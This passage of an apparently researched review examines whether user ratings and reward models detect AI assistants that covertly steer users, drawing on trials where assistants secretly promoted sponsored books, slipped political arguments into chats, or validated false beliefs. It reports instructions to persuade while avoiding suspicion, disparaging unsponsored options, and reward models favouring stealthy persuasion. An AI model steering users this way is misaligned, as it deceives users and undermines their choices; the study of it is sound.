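| Signs that the user's value judgements had been distorted | Substantially below |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Substantially below |

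These results suggest that users penalise harm once they recognise it. People who regretted sending a message wrote things like "it wasn't me", and such conversations got low ratings. People who had come to believe a conspiracy theory mostly kept believing it and saw no reason to complain.

However, the method itself partly produces this contrast. The classifier identifies distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs up. It identifies adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are compliments. The ratings of these two groups therefore add less information than they seem to.

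The regret also has to appear in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message on Monday and regrets it on Thursday may never go back to say so. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted actions in only 0.018% of the conversations in their December sample, which they regard as a lower bound.

### How far the higher ratings can be trusted

Part of the gap in ratings could come from timing. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from a low of 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Risky conversations therefore came disproportionately from months when users rated conversations in general more generously, but their ratings were compared with the average for the whole period.

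In the monthly figures, the thumbs-up rate averaged 82.9% from June onwards. If every risky conversation came from those months and got typical ratings for its time, the group would score about 3 points above the baseline. A larger gap would need an explanation other than timing. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across topics, so a shift from coding to personal advice is unlikely to explain the result.

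The same trends make another of their findings harder to interpret. In months when conversations about mental health were more common, a larger share of those conversations carried a risk (*r* = 0.92). For software development the relationship was reversed (*r* = −0.92). This could mean that people seek out riskier conversations on personal subjects, but two quantities that both climb over 14 months will be correlated whatever the reason. Sharma and colleagues point out that the pattern could arise even if users disliked these conversations, as long as they disliked them less in some areas than in others.

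The raters were also unusual, because most people never click either button, and those who do may be especially pleased or annoyed. Each rating was analysed together with the whole conversation up to that point, so a thumbs-up might reflect a helpful answer in an exchange that also contained a bad one. Most importantly, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A lonely person might be grateful for any patient listener. Laboratory work on sycophancy makes that comparison and finds that people tend to rate agreement higher, which makes the Anthropic result easier to believe but does not establish its size.

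The label is also uncertain. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The beliefs were most often about other people's thoughts and feelings, which are hard to verify from a conversation. Claude may have been wrong to call someone's boyfriend manipulative, but in some cases the description may have been accurate, and neither Claude nor the classifier had direct evidence about him.

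Even if the higher ratings are real, they don't quite measure satisfaction with undetected steering. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for the judgments and advice they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?". A user who thanks Claude for opening her eyes knows that it has influenced her but hasn't noticed that the belief is false. Also, unlike trials with deliberate steering, most of these exchanges involved no outside goal. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, which takes people further in a direction they had already chosen.

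The result still matters for steering because the users who adopted false beliefs had more evidence that something was wrong than a typical steered shopper would. They could see everything Claude said, and many of the claims were extravagant. If they gave high ratings anyway, a user who sees a modest and plausible recommendation is unlikely to notice the steering and give a low rating.

Because the problem is rare, it would be hard to detect in average ratings even if users did object. Suppose an update doubled the rate of severe belief distortion from 0.076% to 0.152%, and users gave a thumbs down to every additional case. Overall approval would fall by about 0.06 percentage points. Anthropic would need around 3.4 million ratings of each version for that drop to reach two standard errors, about six times as many as Sharma and colleagues sampled from 14 months of feedback.

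### Whether a preference model passes the problem on

High ratings affect a model only if they are used to train it. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a risky request, such as a dubious claim to confirm or a plea to be told what to do.
2. The researchers had a smaller model answer them under instructions to be as validating and directive as possible, and kept the 360 prompts most likely to produce a disempowering reply.
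3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply was disempowering.
4. The researchers drew *N* of the 32 replies and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. This is best-of-*N* sampling, and a larger *N* means stronger selection by the preference model.

The share of disempowering replies among the winners stayed roughly level as *N* increased to 32. It would have grown if the preference model favoured such replies and shrunk if it penalised them. The preference model did not appear to favour them, as the raters apparently did, but it did not penalise them either. This fits the weakest version of the claim about feedback, that it fails to penalise influence.

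Some of the individual choices are understandable. In one conversation, a user who has a report due at five o'clock and hasn't eaten by one asks Claude to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. Another gives similar advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If the scores convert to probabilities in the usual way, the first would win about 73% of the time. The grader counted it as disempowering, but many tired people would call it helpful.

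The prompts were also synthetic and chosen to be difficult, so the test does not show how the preference model behaves on ordinary requests. The grader was inconsistent. Sharma and colleagues found replies that it had classified differently for no apparent reason, and others with identical advice that it had separated only because one added a phrase like "you know best". Random errors flatten the curve, so this test could miss a modest leaning in the preference model in either direction.

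## Randomised trials of assistants that secretly promoted a product or a policy

Randomised trials can estimate how users would have rated an assistant that wasn't steering them, which company records don't show. Two large trials from 2026 gave assistants a hidden goal and measured what people thought of them. People shopped for a book in one trial and used a general-purpose chatbot for three months in the other.

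### A bookshop with random sponsors

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one title, which they expected to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495. Each time an assistant searched the catalogue, the software returned the five titles closest to the request and marked one of them at random as sponsored. Someone who chose without regard to sponsorship would pick a sponsored title about 20% of the time.

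About 400 people shopped in each of five ways.

- *Search:* a conventional search page listed sponsored titles first.
- *Neutral chat:* an assistant displayed the sponsored title first, with the catalogue's own descriptions, and did not argue for it.
- *Persuasion:* the assistant described every book in its own words, with instructions to make the sponsored one much more attractive and never to mention the sponsorship.
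- *Labelled persuasion:* the assistant pushed sponsored titles just as hard, but shoppers got a warning in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label.
- *Concealed persuasion:* the assistant had the persuasion instructions and a further order to be subtle enough to avoid suspicion.

| | Chose a sponsored title | Reported bias | Overall experience (1–5) | Satisfaction (1–5) | Kept the book rather than take $1 | Change in keeping after learning the truth |
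|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 3.85 | 4.00 | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 4.16 | 4.19 | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 4.16 | 4.16 | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 4.03 | 4.11 | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 4.08 | 4.11 | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Showing sponsored titles first made little difference, but when the assistant argued for them, shoppers chose them nearly three times as often as they did with search. When the assistant concealed the promotion, shoppers chose sponsored titles about a third less often, but still twice as often as they would have by chance.

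The assistants did much of their steering by criticising the alternatives. Caveats and warnings were more common in descriptions of unsponsored titles than in descriptions of sponsored ones, by 55 percentage points under ordinary persuasion and 38 points under concealed persuasion. Of the techniques Salvi and colleagues tracked, this one was most strongly associated with users choosing a sponsored title, but the link may not be causal because the assistants decided when to use it. Provably false claims were rare, so checking the pitch for the sponsored book would seldom have exposed the bias.

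Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled and concealed versions in a second study, two weeks after the first. Comparisons between the two studies are less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to one or the other, though both studies recruited in the same way.

### How many shoppers noticed

Shoppers rated the session before being asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations, so the question could not have affected their ratings. In the concealed-persuasion group, 14.6% said they had, compared with 10.7% in the neutral chat group and 11.7% of those who used search. The difference of about four percentage points between the two chat groups is small enough to be due to chance.

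But some of the suspicion was justified. In the concealed group, 68% of the titles that shoppers named as favoured were sponsored, compared with 38% in the neutral chat. An estimated 4% to 10% of shoppers noticed the concealed persuasion, which is below the 16.7% break-even rate in the invented example that explains the theory.

That example assumed that people who don't notice steering rate the assistant more highly because of it. The bookshop results give little support to that assumption.

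### How shoppers rated the assistants

Users rated their overall experience 3.85 with the search page, 4.08 with the concealed persuader and 4.16 with the neutral chat. Most of the apparent approval of the persuader was therefore approval of chatting. A company that compared the persuader only with its old search page could easily mistake this for approval of the persuader itself.

Salvi and colleagues write that people who chatted were more satisfied than people who searched. In their supplementary figures, all four chat groups rated their overall experience higher than the search group did. A separate satisfaction score averaged questions on topics including ease of use, relevance and enjoyment, and only the neutral chat and ordinary persuasion groups scored reliably higher on it than the search group.

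In the most relevant comparison, satisfaction was 0.083 points lower with concealed persuasion than with neutral chat (about 0.11 SD; 95% interval −0.189 to 0.022). The trial therefore did not establish that steering lowers satisfaction, but the interval excludes all but a very small increase. With about 400 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD and would often have missed one half that size.

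If the drop is real, the shoppers who noticed the persuasion probably don't account for it. Only about four more people in a hundred reported bias than in the neutral chat, so each of them would have had to rate the session about two points lower to produce the drop. Instead, lukewarm descriptions of four books out of five could have made shopping slightly less pleasant for everyone.

The trial also can't show what steering alone does to satisfaction, because the persuading assistants wrote personal descriptions of the books, whereas the neutral one relied on the catalogue. No group had an assistant that wrote equally lively descriptions but favoured whichever title fitted best. Such a group might have given higher ratings than any of the others.

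### Whether steered buyers were worse off

The sponsored titles were chosen at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good and as relevant as the other four on the screen. A steered shopper lost only the difference in value between the book she would have picked and a random one from the same shortlist. That difference may often have been small, because all the titles came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s.

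Shoppers' own answers are consistent with a small loss or none. Their confidence that the book was a good fit averaged 3.76 out of 5 with concealed persuasion and 3.84 with the neutral chat. Their stated likelihood of reading it within a month was 4.24 and 4.36, respectively. Both differences point towards harm, but neither is statistically reliable after Salvi and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. Shoppers answered before reading the book, so their scores could not reflect whether they liked it once they read it.

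The choice between the book and $1 was meant to measure how much people valued the book they had picked. People in the persuasion groups kept the book at least as often as the others, and no difference between groups was reliable. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants had really convinced people. But about two thirds of shoppers gave up their book for $1, even though the catalogue's average price was $7.40. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. If most people barely wanted the book, the test had little chance of showing that steering had left them with a worse one.

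Averaging satisfaction over all shoppers also dilutes any harm. Concealed persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices by about 14 percentage points over the neutral chat, so at least 86% of shoppers may have ended up with the same kind of book as before. For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting drop in average satisfaction, the other 14 in a hundred would each have had to be about 1.1 points less satisfied on a five-point scale, which is a very large disappointment for someone who has only just chosen a book.

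Real sponsors would not pick titles at random. Some would pay to promote books that sell poorly or earn the shop a higher margin, which would leave buyers worse off than in the trial. Others would pay to reach the readers most likely to enjoy the book, which might not harm buyers and, as Salvi and colleagues point out, could make the persuasion stronger. The trial shows that ratings barely change when steering leads to a similar product, but not how they would change if the product were inferior.

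### What changed when shoppers learned the truth

At the end, Salvi and colleagues told everyone which titles had sponsors and let them choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups. Most people had already taken the dollar, so the drop was larger as a share of those who had kept the book. In the concealed group, 24 of the roughly 154 people who had kept their book (about one in six) gave it up, compared with one in 13 in the search group.

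This comes close to the rough test of whether a buyer would reconsider if she knew the real reason for a recommendation. Most of those who had kept their book did not reconsider. But the figures cover everyone in the group, including the 59% who had not chosen a sponsored title, so reconsidering may have been more common among those who had chosen one.

Some of the drop may be a reaction to the announcement. The rate of keeping fell by 3.2 points even in the neutral chat, where nobody had argued for anything, and by 5.0 points in the labelled group, whose members had known about the sponsorship all along. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the full explanation, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, told people more than a label could. It may also have made them feel they ought to object.

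The labels gave shoppers little protection. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and only 39.9% of people who saw both a warning and a label reported bias. Shoppers rated their overall experience 0.13 points lower with the label than with the same persuasion unlabelled, although this difference was not reliable after correction either. If it is real, a company that optimised for ratings would have a small incentive to remove the label, and buyers would still choose much the same books.

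### Smaller studies of hidden advertising

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a forerunner of the bookshop trial. A GPT-4 shopping assistant asked people about their preferences and subtly steered them towards one product, which changed their choices significantly. The researchers presented the experiment as a proof of concept and expected that companies with more data could steer people more effectively.

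Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested advertising in a general-purpose chatbot in *GenAI Advertising*. Their 179 participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some had a version without advertisements, while others had one that worked products into its replies, with or without a small "Sponsored" link. In one cover letter for a teacher, the chatbot added a sentence about making classroom materials with the design tool Canva.

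Between 67% and 88% of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Even with the disclosure link, about half noticed no disclosure, and hardly anyone clicked on the link. Participants who used GPT-4o rated the version with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers look better sourced. Labelled advertisements scored lower than unlabelled ones on every quality measured.

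This is the clearest sign in these trials that hidden promotion can raise ratings, but it is weak evidence because each group had only about 30 people. With groups that small, a difference had to be about 0.7 SD to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The older GPT-3.5 model got less favourable results, perhaps because it inserted advertisements more clumsily and often kept advertising after users asked it to stop. Approval also fell once the survey asked about advertising, and many participants then called the practice manipulative.

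Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade answers to a standard set of conversation tasks, and it scored the advertising version lower in every category. An automated judge may therefore penalise inserted promotion that people accept, though this test used different questions and a smaller model than the one people had liked.

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, studied where people prefer an advertisement to appear in an answer when one is certain to appear. For each of 258 conversations, they made four versions of the same answer, with the same advertisement at a different point in each. They collected 18,576 judgements comparing pairs of these versions. People tended to prefer the positions where the advertisement was harder to see. When it was labelled, their preference shifted towards the end of the answer.

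They then trained a small model on these judgements, and it predicted people's preferences better than eight leading commercial and open models. A company could use such a model to place advertisements where they bother readers least, which would often be where readers are least likely to notice them. Participants did not compare answers with and without advertisements, so the study does not show that people like hidden advertising. Readers may just dislike interruptions, but training on that dislike would still favour less visible promotion.

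### Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with features similar to ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a stealth version with a hidden instruction about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. This version argued against basic income with supporters and for it with opponents. The rest used the unmodified version, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

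Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money or taxes, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted naturally. A second model checked the chatbot's replies, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

Eight weeks of the stealth version moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.069. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the shift was 1 percentage point for the stealth version and 21 for the open conversation.

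One reason for the gap is that people rarely talked about anything relevant. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Partway through the trial, Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, and exposure would have been lower without them.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between stealth and open conversations. After adjusting for people whose chatbot never argued its side, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 SD on the others, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views did not shift more. The remarks were also short, with sentences naming basic income totalling a median of 54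 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an open one.

An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not what prevented persuasion. For nine days, some participants had a version that secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, while others had one instructed to be balanced. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss the subject, so it reliably came up. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by the final survey, about nine weeks after the pilot ended, it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer reliable. An assistant can apparently persuade people covertly when they want to talk about the topic, as people who ask for a book normally do.

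### What eight weeks of steering did to approval

The stealth version barely changed people's politics but did affect what they thought of the chatbot.

| Measure | Change with the stealth version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot felt biased | +0.120 SD | 0.033 to 0.207 |
| Chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade | +0.128 SD | 0.038 to 0.218 |
| Would recommend it to a friend | −0.113 SD | −0.194 to −0.032 |
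| Would keep using it | −0.113 SD | −0.195 to −0.032 |
| Average of all eight evaluation questions | −0.080 SD | −0.160 to 0.001 |
| Trust in the chatbot | +0.026 SD | −0.035 to 0.087 |
| Messages sent per person over eight weeks | −4.0 messages | −14.5 to 6.5 |

These figures suggest that signals from users can sometimes reveal this kind of steering. Averaged over about 2,000 people, answers to simple questions about recommending the chatbot and continuing to use it differed between the stealth version and the unmodified one.

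The evidence is borderline, however. Velez and colleagues added the evaluation questions to their plan before the final survey but treat the results as exploratory. After they corrected for asking several questions, each of the four measures that moved had a 4.9% probability of a result this large by chance, just under the usual 5% limit. Results that barely pass that limit tend to overstate the true effect. Participants also knew from the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

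It is also unclear how much of the steering that lowered approval went undetected. The trial has no detection rate because participants rated how strongly they agreed that the chatbot felt biased, rather than answering yes or no. The average rating rose by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one person in eight moving up a point. The people who noticed the bias may also have been the ones who no longer wanted to recommend the chatbot, in which case steering lowered approval only when it was noticed.

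People may also have disliked the remarks without suspecting a motive, because a comment about basic income is a distraction when someone has asked for help with a household budget. To separate annoyance from suspicion, the trial would have needed another group whose chatbot made equally frequent remarks about something harmless.

### A reward model's preference for subtlety

Velez and colleagues also used an open-source reward model to compare stealth persuasion with open persuasion. They took 437 messages that the stealth chatbot had answered with a mention of basic income, and had a model answer each one again with instructions to persuade openly. The reward model scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of the pairs, and the average gap was 0.41 SD.

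An assistant trained with that reward model would therefore learn to use passing remarks rather than open advocacy. This matches the illustrative calculation in which training on ratings makes steering less noticeable. The result does not show that training would favour stealth over honesty, because Velez and colleagues did not score replies from the unmodified chatbot.

The closest thing to such a comparison comes from 184 pairs in which the model with the open instructions happened not to mention basic income. In those pairs, the stealth reply scored 0.5 points lower, or about 0.06 SD (3.3 points was 0.41 SD). The 95% interval runs from a penalty of roughly 0.19 SD to a bonus of 0.07 SD. The covert remark therefore appears to have had little effect on the reward model's score, though the interval includes a penalty as large as the drop in people's willingness to recommend the chatbot. The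 pairs are also an imperfect test, because the replies without the remark still came from a model instructed to persuade and may have answered messages that offered a poorer opening for bringing up basic income.

### Why the two large trials seem to disagree

Salvi and colleagues found a large influence but no reliable change in satisfaction, while Velez and colleagues found almost no influence and a measurable loss of goodwill. The estimated effects on approval were nonetheless similar. Satisfaction was about 0.11 SD lower with the assistant that secretly promoted books than with the neutral one, and willingness to recommend or keep using the stealth chatbot fell by 0.113 SD. The Velez trial had more than twice as many people in the relevant groups, so it could detect a difference that the Salvi trial could not. The similarity may still be a coincidence, since the trials asked about different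 things.

The difference in influence is easier to explain. Everyone in the bookshop had come to choose a book, and the assistant promoted certain titles in every set of recommendations. Most had no firm opinion about the books on offer and lost nothing by picking one rather than another. The chatbot's users already had views on basic income, and the subject seldom came up. It is also much easier to sway someone's choice among five similar novels than their opinion on government spending.

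The stealth chatbot may have lost some goodwill because it argued against the view of every user assigned to it. Experiments on sycophancy have found that people like an assistant less when it disagrees with them. No group was given a chatbot that secretly reinforced what they already believed. A sponsor or government could use such a chatbot to energise its existing supporters, and the chatbot's ratings might rise instead of falling. In the bookshop trial, few shoppers would have had any reason to feel contradicted.

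The measures also differ. Shoppers rated one session a few minutes after it began, answering questions about the interface as well as the recommendations. Chatbot users had used it for three months and were asked whether they wanted more of it. Small irritations can add up over that time, and a question about the future may capture them better than a question about how easy the last session was.

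### How many people a company would have to ask

A release test could detect a drop like the one in the stealth trial. The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the drop, *d*, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}=\frac{2\,(2.80)^2}{0.113^2}\approx 1{,}230$$

An AI company can easily get survey answers from 1,230 people for each version, even if few of its users respond. If one user in fifty responds, the company would have to send the survey to 61,500 people per version.

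The same drop is far too small to tell whether an individual reply, or even an individual user, was steered. If willingness to recommend follows a bell curve, a random person from the steered group will be less willing than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

The figure of 1,230 is also optimistic. A company that asked nine questions and applied a strict correction for multiple comparisons would need about 2,050 people per group. If the true drop were half the estimate, it would need about 4,900 per group, even with only one question.

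The length of the test matters more. Velez and colleagues measured the drop in goodwill after eight weeks, whereas Meta's engagement tests typically compare a single week. Only about 21% of the group in the stealth trial had encountered basic income in the first week, compared with 60% by the end. If the loss of goodwill grows in proportion to exposure, it would have been about 0.04 SD after a week, and a company would have needed roughly 10,000 people in each group to detect it. A company could run a test that large, but it would also have to ask users a question that captures the loss.

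In this trial, counting messages could not have replaced asking participants what they thought of the chatbot. Velez and colleagues paid participants $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, so even someone who had stopped liking the chatbot had a reason to open it. The stealth group averaged about 65 conversations over the eight weeks, or roughly eight a week, so the payment probably determined how often many of them used it. Without payment, some of those who had stopped liking the chatbot might have left, and the drop in goodwill would then have appeared in the usage figures. Others might have stayed out of habit, as people often do with products they would not recommend.

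## Consumer studies of satisfaction after manipulated choices

Researchers have studied how people feel about choices that someone else, such as a shop or website, has shaped. Some experiments test whether people recognise their own choices, while others measure their mood or what they buy afterwards.

### Choice blindness

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked them to pick the one they preferred. Sometimes the experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain why they had chosen the face they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

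Hall, Johansson and colleagues later used the method in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one, and were then asked to sample it again and explain their choice. The containers had a compartment at each end, so the researchers could turn one over and serve the product the shopper had rejected. Shoppers did not notice most of the swaps. People detect somewhat more changes when they have firm views. When researchers reversed participants' answers to moral and political questions, the participants caught only between a third and a half of the reversals.

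Swap experiments change the product after people choose it, whereas an assistant steers people before they choose. An older experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson is closer to steering. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Someone who picks a book because an assistant listed it first may likewise say they chose it for the plot.

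We can't tell from this whether the shopper still liked the jam a week later. Wu cites two relevant follow-up studies. In one, swapped preferences for faces carried over into people's later choices, and in the other, people whose political answers researchers had reversed changed how they intended to vote. If people come to prefer what they believe they chose, asking them again later may not reveal the manipulation. But someone eating a jar of jam has many chances to find out that she dislikes it, unlike someone looking at a face.

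### Swapped AI responses

Wu applied the method to the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. After half of the choices, they saw the chosen response alone on a new page and were asked to give a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice.

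Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without comment. Their explanations suggest that this figure covers several different things.

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| That this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response on the page | 21% |
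| Something too vague to fit either, such as "Good response" | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the response the participant had not chosen. One participant picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the other response as "specific and accurate" even though it said that Lucifer was a planet. In a third of cases, people seem to have written from memory and may hardly have looked at the page.

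People can also notice a swap without objecting at the time. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap, and another nine didn't object but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so a company that counted only complaints would have missed them.

Many participants probably had no strong initial preference, since their picks matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance. The page also hid the other response, whereas professional rating tools often keep both on screen.

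The experiment casts doubt on a common check on raters, which is to ask them for their reasons. The explanations people gave after an unnoticed swap were no different in length or timing from genuine ones. The experiment does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because a rating system records the click and nobody normally reverses it afterwards.

Replacing people with AI judges helped only partly. Wu had 15 language models choose between responses and explain their choices, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the error, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could look back at their explanations earlier in the conversation. When Wu had them state a choice without reasons, four became significantly easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claims rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

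### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu also trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference data after randomly reversing some of the labels. The usual quality check is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. For the smaller of two models (86 million parameters), accuracy fell as follows.

| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy |
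|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

With half of the labels reversed, the data contain no information about preferences, and accuracy drops to chance. Before that point, accuracy holds up because it depends only on which response scores higher. If a share *p* of raters prefer response A, and a random share *s* of the labels are reversed, the share of labels that favour A becomes

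$$p'=(1-s)\,p+s\,(1-p)$$

If 60% of people prefer A, the labels favour A 58% of the time when 10% of them are wrong and 54% when 30% are wrong. Most labels still favour A, so a reward model with enough data ranks the pair correctly, but the gap between the two scores shrinks. In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved with about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for a model with 2 billion parameters.

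The smaller gaps affect which responses the reward model selects. Wu used each reward model to select the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. Selection stopped improving these scores once half of the labels were wrong. But the reward model trained on those labels still gave its selections higher scores as the number of responses grew, so a developer who watched only its scores would have seen steady improvement.

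It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is a problem for a shop that sells two equally suitable books, because the choice between them is about as close as possible.

Unlike Wu's random errors, steering would push the labels in one direction. Wu also kept the test labels clean, whereas a company would normally take its test labels from the same raters as its training labels. If an assistant had biased both sets towards one publisher, the reward model could learn the bias, predict the raters' choices well and pass the accuracy check with no drop in its score.

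### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Dark patterns are interface designs that confuse, pressure or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested them on large samples of American adults. Participants first answered questions about privacy. The researchers then falsely claimed to have signed them up for a data protection plan that would be free for a trial period and then charge a monthly fee.

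The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who picked the latter had to state that they did not wish to protect their data. The aggressive version began the same way, but people who still refused then had to get through up to three screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and a final prompt to reconsider.

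Strahilevitz gives the results in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a slide presentation with the same title as the article. Mood is on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean a worse mood.

| | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Average mood | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
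| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Quit the survey | – | 1.5% | 11.1% |

The mild version more than doubled acceptance, with no statistically significant change in mood (about 0.05 SD). The aggressive version worsened mood by about 0.53 SD. This is what we would expect if people penalise manipulation only when it becomes unpleasant.

The people who accepted the plan were in no worse a mood than they would have been without the dark patterns, even in the aggressive version. The bad mood came entirely from people who declined. If those who accepted averaged the same as the control group, those who declined must have averaged about 4.7. There is a simple explanation, which is that someone who accepted on the first screen never saw the countdowns. But it means that the negative feedback came from the people on whom the manipulation had failed. (The two groups also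 sorted themselves, and people who accept things readily may be harder to annoy.)

A company that counted only sign-ups would choose the aggressive version, even after allowing for everyone who quit. If it also tracked mood and departures, it might choose the mild version, but neither measure would give it a reason to return to the plain one. The question about freedom to refuse looks more useful because its average fell by 0.4 points in the mild version, although people still felt mostly free.

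In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tactics by showing each person between none and three of them. Two tactics put people in a significantly better mood than the control version did: a false warning that only three trial memberships were left, and a price hidden in small grey print. A free month would look more attractive to someone who hadn't read what the second month costs. Manipulation therefore improved feedback in these two cases, at least until the first bill.

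Another tactic gave a rough measure of detection. Some participants had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. Of these, 33.4% answered yes and so signed up, but only half of those who signed up said afterwards that they had accepted the plan. One in six of those asked had therefore bought it without knowing. Confusion may still have reduced goodwill, since people who spent longer on the question were less interested in taking part in later research.

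Participants reported all of these moods a few minutes after the choice, and nobody paid for the plan. Almost three quarters of participants in the second experiment said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would actually cancel. If he is right, cancellations would understate how many people had not wanted the plan.

### People who know what they want to protect

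People might resist manipulation if they were on their guard. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment in which Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues built a fake streaming service that looked much like Netflix. More than 1,500 people signed up and made six privacy decisions. The researchers told half to choose as they normally would and the other half to protect their privacy as much as possible.

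Dark patterns led people in both groups to give away more data. Having a goal gave some protection, according to University of Chicago Computer Science, but the tactics still worked on many people who were trying to share less. The site used repeated requests, preselected options, extra clicks and less prominent text, all visible on the screen. A careful user has less evidence of steering when an assistant hides its reasons.

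The experiment measured what people chose but not how they felt about it later. Later feelings might not reveal much about privacy choices anyway, because someone who let a streaming service sell her viewing history may never connect that decision with anything that happens to her, and so has no occasion to regret it.

### Recognising manipulation in a chatbot's reply

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, a study of dark patterns in conversation, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29, many of whom had studied computing or design. Each participant read 11 pairs of replies, one neutral and one using a manipulative tactic. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, then which reply the participant preferred.

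Participants noticed some tactics far more often than others. Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed brand favouritism, but only 19 noticed padding that prolonged the conversation and only 17 noticed excessive flattery. Participants tended to miss tactics that resembled ordinary politeness or thoroughness, and some were too focused on getting their answer to notice anything else.

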